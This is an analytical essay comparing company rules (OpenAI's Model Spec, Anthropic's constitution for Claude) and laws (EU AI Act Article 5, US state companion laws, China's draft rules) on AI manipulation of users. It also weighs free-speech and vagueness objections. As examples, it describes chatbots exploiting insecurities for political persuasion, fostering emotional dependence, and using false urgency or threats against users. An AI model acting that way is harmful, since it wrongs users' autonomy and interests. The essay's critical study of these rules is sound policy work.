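The documents in which companies set out how their models should behave apply to every conversation, however little is at stake. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI also wants its models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

The most specific rule concerns politics. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules forbids its models to produce content meant to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, and no developer or user can override this. A model may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In a harder example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to talk him out of his choice of candidate. The model should offer information relevant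 to his interests and general arguments for the other side, without tailoring its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

The experiments give this rule limited support. In the largest, tailoring added very little to a model's effect on political opinions, while untargeted arguments full of facts, which OpenAI permits, had a much larger effect. If the rule is meant to prevent changes in public opinion, it restricts the weaker method. It makes more sense as a rule about respect, because exploiting someone's insecurities wrongs them whether or not they change their vote.

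OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe another rule that developers can't override. It discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, so a companion app built on an OpenAI model should not beg its users to stay. But OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It also promises to be open about significant changes to how its own products behave but only encourages other developers to do the same, so Ruth's bank could keep its instructions to the chatbot secret.

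Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to the philosophers' definitions. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that use Claude can restrict what it does but may not turn it against users' basic interests, for example through false urgency or threats. These rules govern Claude's own attempts to influence people. Claude may write a persuasive essay on request even if it would not sincerely defend the essay, and other rules determine whether the request is too harmful.

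### Which kind of harm each rule recognises

| Rule | What has to be shown | View of harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | An unfair technique or a protected vulnerability, and significant harm | Mainly outcome |
| EU code of practice | A model's potential to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people or of powerful ones | Outcome on a large scale |
| Californian and New York companion laws | A missing disclosure or suicide procedure | Outcome, with a little process |
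| China's draft rules | Emotional manipulation or a design meant to cause dependence | Process and outcome |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | An ability that could lead to severe harm | Outcome on a large scale |
| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | An unfair method | Process |

The division has a practical explanation. A state that fines a company needs evidence that would stand up in court, and a financial loss is easier to prove than a loss of autonomy. A company that trains a model rarely learns what happened to the user, so it can work only on what the model writes. As a result, the rules that define manipulation most broadly are the most weakly enforced.

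Laws and company rules do little to protect the environment in which people form beliefs. The code covers damage to democratic processes, and Anthropic wants Claude to play a good part in an "epistemic ecosystem" that AI increasingly shapes. But none of these rules would apply to the hundreds of fluent, uninformed articles about running a café that make it harder for Ruth to find an expert, because no author manipulates her and no single article does significant harm. The rule on labelling AI-generated text comes closest to applying, but an author who has checked the article and takes responsibility for it can leave the label off.

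### Free speech and vagueness

Free speech exists largely so that people can persuade each other, and a government that could punish "manipulative" arguments might use that power against its opponents. China's draft rules illustrate the danger, since they listed emotional manipulation alongside content that harms national honour or spreads rumours. In the United States, the First Amendment makes a general ban on manipulative speech very hard to defend. Courts are more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, which may be one reason states have preferred such laws.

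Defenders of regulation can reply that a chatbot is a product, and that its maker has no more right to a dangerous design than a car maker. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.ai refused, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case later settled, leaving the question open. Even if a company has no right to speak through its chatbot, users may have a right to read what it writes. The father who wants his politics challenged has a good claim to the best arguments against them, but under OpenAI's rule he gets a weaker version for the sake of other people.

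The requirement of significant harm partly addresses this objection, because Article 5 does not punish anyone for a misleading argument that only changes someone's opinion. But the same requirement also allows much of what Susser and colleagues would call manipulation.

The other common complaint is that the wording is vague. A company can't easily tell when an impairment becomes "appreciable" or a harm "significant", and a cautious one may remove all warmth from its chatbot to be safe. The Commission's examples help, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean. Some of the wording is older, though. Since 2005, EU consumer law has forbidden practices that "materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour, so courts have had two decades to work out what that covers.

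Rules about methods are even vaguer than rules about results. People often disagree about whether a subtle reply is manipulative, so a fine based on such judgments would depend partly on luck. A company revising its own model loses little if it sometimes removes a sentence that wasn't manipulative, so it can use a broader standard than a court. Legislators who want to regulate methods as well as results could ban specific practices that are easy to check, such as inventing a deadline or hiding a sponsor, and leave disputed cases to companies' own rules.
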